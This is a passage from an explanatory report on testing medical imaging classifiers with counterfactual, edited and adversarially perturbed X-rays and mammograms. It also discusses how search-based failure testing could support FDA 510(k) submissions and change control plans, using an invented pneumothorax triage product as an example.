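### Weaker results on mammograms

The second test used EMBED, a collection of more than 290,000 mammograms. The team trained nine classifiers on images from one scanner model and tested them on images from three others. The classifiers sorted breasts into four density categories rather than looking for cancer. The correlation between predicted and real changes in performance fell to 0.69. The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 96% of cases but underestimated how much performance would drop.

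The table shows how far, on average, the predictions were from the real change. The last column gives the result for the best of the five simple changes in each row, which overstates how well they predict, since nobody would know in advance which one to pick.

| Change | Metric | Error with counterfactual images | Error with the best simple change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, to Philips | Average precision | 0.017 | 0.041 |
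| Chest X-ray, to IDC | Average precision | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Chest X-ray, to male patients | Average precision | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Chest X-ray, to female patients | Average precision | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Mammogram, to Senograph 2000D | AUC | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Mammogram, to Lorad Selenia | AUC | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Mammogram, to Clearview CSm | AUC | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The Senograph result is the most worrying. The simple changes predicted almost no loss in AUC on this scanner, and those predictions were off by 0.033 to 0.040. Predictions from the counterfactual images were off by 0.031, so they can't have captured much of the real drop. A manufacturer therefore could not give hospitals a reliable AUC by subtracting the predicted loss from the AUC it measured.

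The simple changes were also at a disadvantage because each had one fixed strength, whatever the target scanner, so each gave the same prediction for a move to Philips as for a move to IDC. A stronger baseline would adjust the images' contrast and sharpness to match the target scanner's.

### How far the result reaches

The observations are not independent, so Stammel and colleagues give no p-values. In the mammography test, the same nine classifiers appear three times each, and all are tested on the same three sets of real images. The study includes only five scanner changes from which to judge whether the method works for a new scanner. The results on real images are also uncertain, because the two matched sets of chest X-rays from the scanner test contained only 153 and 121 cases of pneumonia.

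A bigger practical limit is that the generator learned from images taken on all the scanners, including the target ones, though it did not need diagnoses for those images. The method could therefore help a manufacturer that has many images from a scanner but few confirmed cases of the disease. It can't predict how a classifier will perform on a scanner that has not been released yet.

The study also compares averages, so it does not show whether a classifier that misses pneumonia on a patient's counterfactual image would miss it on a real image of that patient from the other scanner. Checking this would require X-raying the same people on both scanners.

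### Removing the disease and keeping the drain

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) edits one part of an X-ray instead of changing the look of the whole image. It uses a diffusion model, trained on 487,680 chest X-rays to turn noise into an image in many small steps. The user supplies a written prompt and usually two outlines, one around the area to change and one around anything that must stay the same.

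The program adds noise to the X-ray and then removes it step by step. The prompt steers the result inside the first outline, for example towards a healthy lung. Elsewhere, the program removes the noise without a prompt so the edited area blends in. After each step, it restores the original content inside the second outline.

The second outline is necessary because generators learn shortcuts too. Most patients with a chest drain in the training images also had a pneumothorax, so when the team used an earlier editing method to remove a pneumothorax, it also removed the drain.

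*RadEdit* tested a classifier for the drain problem that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found. In one public collection, only 1% of the images show a drain without a pneumothorax, and the test set had 16 of them. *RadEdit* produced 628 more by erasing the pneumothorax and keeping the drain. A second experiment erased signs of COVID-19 from X-rays. One classifier in that experiment had been trained on positive cases from different hospitals than the negative cases, so it could succeed by recognising the hospital.

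| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, trained on the collection with the drain problem | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to outline the disease and the drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19, positive and negative cases from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, positive and negative cases from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |

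The second and fourth rows are controls. If clumsy editing had caused the errors, the better-trained classifiers should have failed too. They mostly didn't, so the edits probably exposed a real weakness. Pérez-García and colleagues also cite a study by Rueckel and colleagues that found the same bias on real X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax. The failure on edited images matches this failure on real patients, although the researchers knew about the real one before they started.

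The 17.9% is a specificity, because none of the edited images shows a pneumothorax, and it applies to a group that makes up 1% of the collection. It does not predict accuracy in a clinic. Misclassifying 82% of that group lowers overall accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. On a ward where doctors take X-rays to check whether a drain has worked, the same weakness could affect a large share of the images.

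*RadEdit* tests for a weakness that somebody already suspects, and it needs outlines of the disease. The counterfactual method needs only a record of which scanner took each image, and it can predict a change in performance even if nobody has guessed the cause. Pérez-García and colleagues warn that worse performance on edited images doesn't necessarily indicate worse performance in the real world, because the edits may be poor.

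### Does the image still show what its label says?

As Riccio and Tonella found with everyday images, an altered image may no longer match its original label. Better generators have not solved this problem. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, a diffusion model altered pictures of pizzas and teddy bears until a classifier misclassified them. At the larger of two step sizes, people recognised at least 94% of the results as real-world objects. Of those, 86% of the pizza images but only 56% of the teddy bear images still showed the original object.

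*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) added diseases to healthy chest X-rays using written prompts, without outlining the area to change. A radiologist and a radiology resident reviewed 800 of the edited images and judged 93% realistic. For six of the eight diseases, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most prompts that asked for a different disease, and in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs.

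In the same study's stress test, Cooke and colleagues added one disease at a time and found that four existing models' scores for other diseases rose too. They concluded that the models use one disease as a shortcut to another. That is plausible, but if an image made to show one disease also shows an enlarged heart, a model is right to report it. They compared the scores with how often the readers saw each pair of diseases together, which is a reasonable correction. They also point out that the readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, so the 93% may be too optimistic.

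The attempt to fix the weakness provides more persuasive evidence. A classifier trained on both real and edited X-rays had a higher AUC on real images from other hospitals for five of six diseases, by 1% to 11%. If the edited images had revealed only quirks of the generator, training on them should not have helped much with real patients. But the gain could also come from using many more training images.

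A generated X-ray can look real and still not match its label. Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025), in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, showed 160 real and 320 generated chest X-rays to a radiologist with 13 years' experience and two residents. When asked to pick the generated image from a pair, the readers gave an answer about 58% of the time and were right in 50.4% of those cases, no better than chance. They then judged whether each image matched its label. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage of images labelled as having the finding in which the readers saw it. The second is the percentage of images labelled as free of the finding in which they agreed it was absent. A GAN is an older type of image generator.

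| Finding | Real images | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 48% / 63% | 40% / 79% | 92% / 22% |
| Enlarged heart | 85% / 70% | 93% / 80% | 100% / 53% |
| Lung opacity | 42% / 93% | 7% / 93% | 27% / 62% |
| Pleural effusion | 70% / 95% | 61% / 98% | 83% / 98% |

The diffusion model's pleural effusions were at least as recognisable as real ones. The readers saw a lung opacity in only 7% of the GAN images that were supposed to have one, so a classifier that "missed" the rest would usually have agreed with the readers. They also saw atelectasis in 78% of the diffusion model's images that should have been free of it. The generators do not explain all of the disagreement, since the readers saw only 42% of the opacities in real images, partly because the images were just 256 pixels wide.

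Small lesions seem easier to erase convincingly than large ones. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (Garcia, Mourão and colleagues, 2026) replaced breast lesions with generated healthy tissue. A radiologist with more than 35 years' experience rated 70 edited and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which, and gave the edited ones slightly lower marks for realism and healthy-looking tissue. Six other radiologists rated 100 edited images and found them less convincing when the erased area was larger. A tester could use a result like this to set a maximum size for edits.

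### What a network can see and a radiologist can't

Radiologists are not very good at spotting generated images. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that only 7 of 17 radiologists noticed that some X-rays were artificial, and that once they knew, they classified 70% to 75% of the images correctly. RSNA announced the study in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and generated images, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM, so generated images can show disease clearly. The images that a search keeps are likely to be less clear-cut.

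How realistic generated images seem also depends on what raters are asked. In *SurgRFO* (2026), two raters gave similar quality scores to real chest X-rays and to generated ones containing foreign objects. But when asked to identify the generated images, they mistook only 30% and 25% of them for real.

Neural networks are much better than people at telling generated images from real ones. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) describes a detector that flagged all 1,000 images in one set of generated chest X-rays and 93.5% of the 5,000 in another, but only 4.8% of real ones. Generated images evidently contain traces that a network can detect. A diagnostic classifier might react to those traces instead of the simulated scanner or disease, even if a radiologist has approved the images.

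One control is to run each image through the generator without requesting any change. If the classifier's score still shifts, the generator caused the shift. *RadEdit* uses another control, a second classifier that should be able to handle the change.

Generated images can still be useful despite these traces. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) also found that networks easily distinguish real everyday images from generated ones. But among classifiers trained only on generated images, those that made more errors on generated test images tended to make more errors on real ones. This is consistent with the counterfactual results, which were much more accurate about the direction of a change than its size.

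### Tiny noise chosen to do the most damage

Adversarial noise avoids the problem of wrong labels because the change is too small to see. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) tested its effect on a model that rates CT image quality and does not diagnose patients. The model predicts how confidently, on a scale from 0 to 3, a person would see a small cylinder in a scan of a plastic phantom, and it locates the cylinder. Hospitals could use such ratings to choose the lowest radiation dose that still gives a usable image.

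The simplest attack uses the network's gradients to shift every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error:

Altered image = original image + ε × (+1 or −1 for each pixel)

An attack that added invisible noise changed the model's rating for up to 75% of the images. A slower attack that looks for the smallest effective change succeeded on 52%. Any change of rating counted as a success, even a drop from 3 to 2, so some of these failures would matter little.

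There is a good argument that adversarial noise matters only if somebody attacks the system. For tiny changes, a network's score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels. Adversarial noise makes every pixel push the score the same way, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. If the weights are similar in size, the adversarial effect is larger by a factor of about the square root of the number of pixels, which is 224 for a 224 by 224 image. A scanner will therefore practically never produce the harmful pattern by chance. Riccio and Tonella also consider pixel noise more relevant to security testing than to testing whether a system works in ordinary use.

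Many studies have been unrealistic even as security tests. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 studies. Only five considered an attacker without full access to the model, and each of the 16 used a single collection of chest X-rays. Some had reported attacks that succeeded almost every time, but when the team tested seven models on three collections, the results varied greatly and some models resisted well. They add that experts often disagree about a chest X-ray, so one doctor may accept a model's answer that another considers wrong.

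The opposing view is that the noise reveals fragile features, which are patterns that a model relies on but a doctor would ignore. A new scanner or different image-processing software might disturb the same patterns without any attacker. Balli and colleagues offer some support for this. They measured 93 properties of 723 images before and after the attacks, and most barely changed. But when the simple attack changed a rating, one measure of fine texture had shifted by about 35% on average. Training the model on adversarial images cut the slower attack's success rate from 52% to 7% without reducing the model's agreement with human observers.

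The two views differ on whether adversarial noise and real changes of scanner disturb the same features. The CT study can't resolve this, because all its images came from one phantom on one scanner. The *CoRPA* results give some reason to doubt that they do, since resistance to standard attacks mostly did not carry over to clinical changes. A classifier's resistance or vulnerability to adversarial noise is therefore weak evidence of how it will cope with a new hospital. The repeated exposures of the breast phantom by Alström and colleagues are more informative about clinics, because the noise that changed those scores came from an ordinary scanner at a normal dose.

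## What could such testing add to the evidence submitted before sale?

The results of a search for failures could support narrow claims about where a product fails, whether a new version is harder to break, how poor an image can be before the product becomes unreliable, and whether an update has brought back old problems. They cannot replace a sensitivity figure in a submission to the FDA, because a search does not show how often a failure will happen in a clinic.

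### Four claims a search could support

Manufacturers must already warn users about conditions in which their software could fail, and searching for failures could give them test results on which to base those warnings. For example, a manufacturer that wants to warn that its product misses more pneumothoraces on low-contrast X-rays would first need failures that radiologists have confirmed on valid test images. It would then need to measure the miss rate under the same condition in randomly chosen patients who were not included in the search. This evidence cannot replace the standalone test or show that conditions missing from the label are safe, so the label should also list the changes that the manufacturer tried without finding a problem.

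To claim that a new version is harder to break than an earlier one, or than the predicate, the manufacturer has to test both classifiers with the same seeds, the same allowed changes and the same number of tests. It also has to search for failures in each version separately. Running the new version on the old version's failures would save time but bias the comparison, because the old version fails on every one of those images by definition, while an equally fragile version that fails on different images would look much better. A manufacturer can run these searches on its own earlier products but seldom on a competitor's, because it needs a working copy. Even if the new version is clearly harder to break, that result does not replace a comparison of sensitivity and specificity on ordinary patients, since the new version could handle tilted images better and still miss more disease.

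An operating limit is a boundary beyond which users should not rely on the software, such as a minimum contrast. To set this limit, the manufacturer needs to degrade images from many patients in measured steps and report the sensitivity at each step. The product also has to measure the contrast of each new image so that users know when the limit applies. A search is useful because it tests combinations of degradations. For example, a classifier might tolerate an 8-degree tilt at normal contrast but only 3 degrees at low contrast. Tests on simulated degradation cannot replace tests on real X-rays of poor quality, which may have other faults.

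After updating a classifier, the manufacturer can retest it on a fixed list of confirmed failures to see whether old problems have returned. It also needs to search for new failures that the update may have caused. The check is only convincing if the manufacturer wrote the acceptance criteria before seeing the updated classifier's results. Neither the list nor the search can replace a test on new patients or monitoring after sale.

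### A protocol for an invented triage product

Suppose a manufacturer is preparing a 510(k) for software that moves chest X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax up the radiologist's queue. The software raises an alert when the score reaches 0.50. The search can follow Downing and colleagues' loop, which stops after a preset number of tests. Before running any tests, the manufacturer records the settings below in a dated document. All the figures are made up, and s′ is again the score for the altered image.

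| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Missed disease | V = 0.50 − s′, for patients whose CT scan shows a pneumothorax |
| False alarm | V = s′ − 0.50, for patients whose CT scan shows none |
| Allowed changes | Tilt up to 8 degrees; contrast from 65% to 130% of typical; noise up to 1.8 times typical |
| Seeds | 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 without, each from a different patient |
| Test budget | 1,000 altered images per seed in each of five runs |
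| Review | Two radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements |

The manufacturer sets the allowed changes by measuring tilt, contrast and noise in 20,000 stored X-rays covering every scanner model on the label. For each scanner model, it finds the range that contains the middle 98% of images, then uses the widest of these ranges. Pooling all the images first could produce a range that excludes every image from a scanner that supplied fewer than 1% of them. Imaging the same phantom on each scanner would help separate differences between scanners from differences between patients.

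The limits apply to the finished image, so if an X-ray is already tilted by 6 degrees, the program can turn it only 2 degrees further in that direction. The program also rejects combinations of tilt, contrast and noise that are unlike any stored image, because each value can be normal even if the three never occur together.

The manufacturer keeps the seeds separate from the training images and the standalone test set, and chooses them without looking at their scores. Developers who search the standalone test set learn about its images, so they can no longer get an unbiased accuracy figure from it. At least 200 of the pneumothorax seeds show no chest drain, because undiagnosed patients most need the alert.

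Each seed has its own test budget so that the search can't use most of its tests on a few fragile images. The manufacturer runs the search five times because random mutations make each run different. The five runs total 3 million tests, which take about 17 hours at 50 images per second.

Say the product misses 18 of the 300 pneumothoraces on the unaltered images, for a sensitivity of 94%, and the search makes it miss another 48. For each of those 48 X-rays, the program takes the failure with the smallest changes and undoes them one at a time, keeping only those needed to cause the failure. The radiologists then see the 48 results mixed with 60 altered images that passed and 30 unaltered ones, without the scores. They can no longer see the pneumothorax in six of the failures and think no scanner could have produced three others, which leaves 39 confirmed failures. Even if they find nothing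 wrong with the 60 altered images that passed, by the rule of three up to 5% of such images could be invalid, and a pass on an invalid image is weak evidence that the product works.

The program groups the 39 failures by the changes that caused them. Lower contrast alone causes 21, while 11 occur only with tilt and lower contrast together, 5 occur only with extra noise, and 2 fit no pattern. To investigate the largest group, the manufacturer lowers the contrast of X-rays from 200 new patients with a CT-confirmed pneumothorax.

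| Contrast, compared with a typical image | Detected, out of 200 | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 188 | 94% | 90% to 97% |
| 90% | 186 | 93% | 89% to 96% |
| 80% | 180 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 70% | 162 | 81% | 75% to 86% |

If the manufacturer decided beforehand that the lower end of the interval must be at least 85%, the operating limit is 80% of typical contrast. Below that limit, the product should display a message that the lack of an alert means little. If 3% of the stored X-rays fall below the limit, a hospital also knows roughly how often to expect the message. The manufacturer should then check the limit on as many real low-contrast X-rays of pneumothorax patients as it can find.

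The report to FDA includes the dated protocol, the exact software version, the source of the ranges and the results of all five runs. It counts the seeds that failed rather than the altered images. For each cause of failure, the manufacturer explains what it did. It might put the contrast limit on the label, retrain the classifier to handle tilt and repeat the whole test, and give a reason for not addressing the two unexplained failures. The report should also include the nine failures that the radiologists rejected, so that FDA can check whether any were real misses.

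### Writing the search into a change control plan

A manufacturer that retrains a classifier may need a new 510(k) before releasing the update. With a predetermined change control plan, it can make changes that FDA has authorised in advance without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts: the specific changes planned, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), and FDA's summary of the 2025 version lists the same three parts.

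Much of FDA's 2024 text would suit search-based testing. The agency recommends fixing acceptance criteria in advance. It also asks manufacturers which challenging cases they will test and which high-risk subgroups they need to evaluate, including groups defined by how the images were acquired. Confirmed failures found by the search would be a good source of challenging cases.

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each update with both the original product and the version it replaces, to guard against a slow decline. If each of five updates were one percentage point less sensitive than the version before it, the last would be five points less sensitive than the original.

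Suppose the invented product's first update adds more tilted and low-contrast X-rays to the training images. Both versions flag 275 of the 300 unaltered pneumothorax seeds. Separate searches find confirmed failures on 37 of these seeds for the original and 25 for the update. Since 18 seeds fail in both, the update fixes 19 and breaks 7. If the versions were equally easy to break, a split this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The update seems harder to break overall, but the manufacturer should look at the seven new failures before releasing it, because they might all be patients without chest drains.

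If an update misses an acceptance criterion and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

A plan covers only the changes it describes. FDA gives the example of software that prioritises chest X-rays showing a possibly misplaced feeding tube. The plan for this software allows retraining for higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines. If the manufacturer uses the same images to train the software to find a pneumothorax, the manufacturer must file a new submission, even though the new function has the same sensitivity and specificity as the old one.

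Manufacturers also have to follow the methods in their plans. In another of FDA's examples, a company has to use a different reference standard than it had specified, so it needs a new submission. A manufacturer that named one particular search program in its plan could have the same problem if that program became obsolete. It would be safer to specify the requirements, seeds, ranges and budget, and how the manufacturer will check that a replacement program is at least as good at finding failures.

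A manufacturer whose predicate is a product with a change plan must compare its own device with the version from before any changes under that plan, unless FDA has since cleared a changed version. Anyone who wants to include a search in that comparison needs a working copy of the older software.

Few products have change control plans so far. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, and only 12 of the records refer to a plan. Manufacturers have good reason to want one, since the median traditional 510(k) took 170.5 days that quarter. FDA has also created a class II device type for radiology software that uses machine learning to take measurements and has a change control plan, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools*. The idea may spread beyond the United States, as the International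 Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2025) has proposed similar plans, also with acceptance criteria set in advance.

### Early feedback and FDA's own tools

Carey reports that when FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition, it encouraged companies to use change control plans and to talk to the agency through its Q-Submission Program. Manufacturers can use this program to request feedback or a meeting before they submit a product. The best time to ask about a search is before running it, when the manufacturer could show FDA its requirements, alteration ranges and review plan, and ask whether the results could support a warning on the label. If the manufacturer asks after the search, FDA cannot easily tell whether the results influenced those choices.

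FDA also publishes test methods, software and datasets from its own laboratories in its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog*. The tool closest to search-based testing is DRAGen (Decision Region Analysis for Generalizability). Burgon, Petrick and colleagues (2024) explain in *A tool for the assessment of AI generalizability via decision space composition* that it is needed because manufacturers can find it hard to collect test images that represent all the patients a product is meant for.

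DRAGen creates virtual samples from images labelled by diagnosis and patient group, runs a trained classifier on them and reports how often the classifier gives each answer. If 80% of the samples made from young women's X-rays were classified as "no pneumothorax", the classifier would probably make more misses than false alarms on young women unlike those in the test set. In a simulation study, one answer tended to dominate, and that answer indicated which type of error was more common among patients on whom the classifier generalised poorly.

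Such testing shows a manufacturer which error to look for, but not how often it will occur. FDA says nobody yet knows how many samples a reliable estimate needs. DRAGen works only on classifiers with two possible answers and requires the model itself in a particular file format, so a hospital could not normally use it on a commercial product.

The catalogue's synthetic images could help manufacturers set operating limits. FDA built M-SYNTH, a set of 45,000 mammograms, by simulating breasts of different densities, adding a mass to half of them and simulating the X-rays. The developers know which breasts contain a mass because they added the masses themselves, so they avoid the problem of generated images that no longer match their labels. The images cover five radiation doses, from 20% to 100% of the recommended level, so a manufacturer can measure how detection changes as the dose falls.

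The results are more useful for trends than for exact figures. Networks trained on real mammograms generally did worse on M-SYNTH, but breast density and mass size affected their performance in much the same way as for networks trained on M-SYNTH. In May 2026 FDA added T-SYNTH, with 9,000 simulated three-dimensional breast images. FDA warns that neither dataset can fully replace images of real patients. Both datasets cover only breast imaging, so the maker of a pneumothorax product would need an equivalent for chest X-rays. FDA is still researching the area, and its *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* lists one project on using adversarial examples to help models generalise and another on better ways to evaluate synthetic medical data.

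Even when a tool is in the catalogue, FDA reviewers decide whether its results are valid scientific evidence. FDA (2026) explained this in a letter of 4 May, which refused a request to remove a tool that tests CT image quality. The request came from the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and Xin He, an FDA employee. FDA wrote that using the tools is voluntary and that manufacturers must judge whether one suits their purpose. It also wrote that the CT tool alone is not enough to support claims about particular patients or diseases.

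The complaint was partly that the tool could not be falsified. FDA replied that the hypothesis has to be falsifiable, not the tool used to test it. The same reasoning applies to a search, where the safety requirement is the hypothesis and a confirmed violation shows that the classifier does not always meet it. But a weak search could miss violations, so a manufacturer that reports few failures should also show that its search can find them. It could run the search on a copy of the classifier deliberately made worse at handling low contrast.

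### Fuzzing as evidence of security

FDA already recommends fuzzing for cybersecurity. In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance finalised in February, the agency asks manufacturers for evidence of security testing, including fuzz testing and tests with malformed and unexpected inputs. The aim is to find crashes, memory corruption and other unintended behaviour, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026).

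A security fuzzer might give the program an image file that states the wrong image size, to see whether the program crashes or exposes a weakness an attacker could use. Testers can recognise a crash without a radiologist. An ordinary X-ray tilted by 6 degrees would pass this security test even if the product then missed a pneumothorax in the image. FDA's acceptance of fuzzing for security therefore shows that its reviewers can work with results from automated searches for failures, but it does not commit them to accepting such results as evidence about diagnosis.

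FDA's advice on reporting security tests would also work well for safety tests of imaging classifiers. For penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, the agency asks for the testers' independence and expertise and the test's scope, duration, methods and results. For all security tests, it asks manufacturers to explain why they left any finding unfixed or deferred it to a later release.

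### Pass marks and trivial failures

There is no agreed maximum for the number of failures a search may find in a diagnostic classifier, and FDA's current rules for subgroup tests do not set a minimum performance either. A fixed maximum would mean little because a longer or better search finds more failures. Manufacturers can compare two versions or write a warning without one. An operating limit does need a pass mark, but it can be an ordinary one, such as the 85% in the protocol.

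The catalogue includes DxGoals, a program for setting such goals. It uses the probability of disease before the test and the acceptable probability after it. Suppose 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, and the manufacturer wants no more than 0.2% of those without an alert to have one. With a specificity of 90%, the product then needs a sensitivity of at least 91%. The manufacturer and FDA would still have to agree on the 0.2%.

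Manufacturers might also fear that a search will produce too many trivial failures to handle. Grouping failures by cause helps a great deal. In the invented example, a search that may have saved thousands of failed images ends with three causes and two unexplained cases. FDA acknowledges in its cybersecurity guidance that, in testing other than security testing, a manufacturer may reasonably leave a defect unfixed if its effect is small or unlikely. The same should apply here, but a manufacturer that calls a failure unlikely needs data on how often the condition that triggers it occurs in clinics.

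### Tuning to the test

Developers who know the test can train the classifier to pass it. If they retrain it on its saved failures, it may learn to handle those images and little else. This risk is greatest when a manufacturer repeats the same check after every update. FDA raises a similar concern about change control plans and asks how manufacturers that reuse test data will avoid learning too much about it.

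Testers could discourage training for the test by withholding some seeds and some kinds of image change from developers, and by using new seeds for each update. An outside laboratory could keep the withheld seeds and changes. Training for the test can still help patients if the classifier learns to cope with every level of contrast found in clinics. Testing it on the withheld changes would show whether it has also become more robust in general.

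### Cost and disclosure

Harrison.ai has already called the US route burdensome in a petition, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, and a search would add to the work. Computing is a small part of that work. The protocol's review of missed pneumothoraces takes 276 readings. Even if reviewing the false alarms takes as many again, the total is far below the 9,000 readings a reader study can take. Collecting X-rays from 500 patients with a CT-confirmed pneumothorax would probably be harder for a small company.

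Shared tools would reduce the cost of testing. FDA notes that manufacturers without their own methods can use its catalogue instead of developing them. In RSNA's Daily Bulletin, Allyn quotes Aldo Badano of FDA making a similar point about innovators who can build a product but lack the capacity to work out how to assess it. A public set of seeds would help small companies most, but it would also make it easier to tune a classifier to the test. An independent laboratory could avoid this by running the search for many companies on private images.

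As long as testing is voluntary, the need to disclose failures will give some manufacturers a reason not to look for them. A manufacturer that runs a search may find failures it has to explain to FDA, while a competitor that never searched would have none to explain. FDA could reduce this disadvantage by treating a known failure with a clear warning more favourably than an untested condition, or remove most of it by asking every manufacturer for a basic search.

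FDA recommends that public summaries of change control plans describe the testing methods and performance requirements but leave out trade secrets. Public summaries of search results could likewise describe the failure conditions and operating limits while keeping the images confidential. Publishing raw failure counts would be a mistake, because buyers might compare them and avoid the product that its manufacturer had searched most thoroughly. Voluntary results could also make the market look better than it is, since a company could try a quick search in private and commission a formal one only if it expected to do well.
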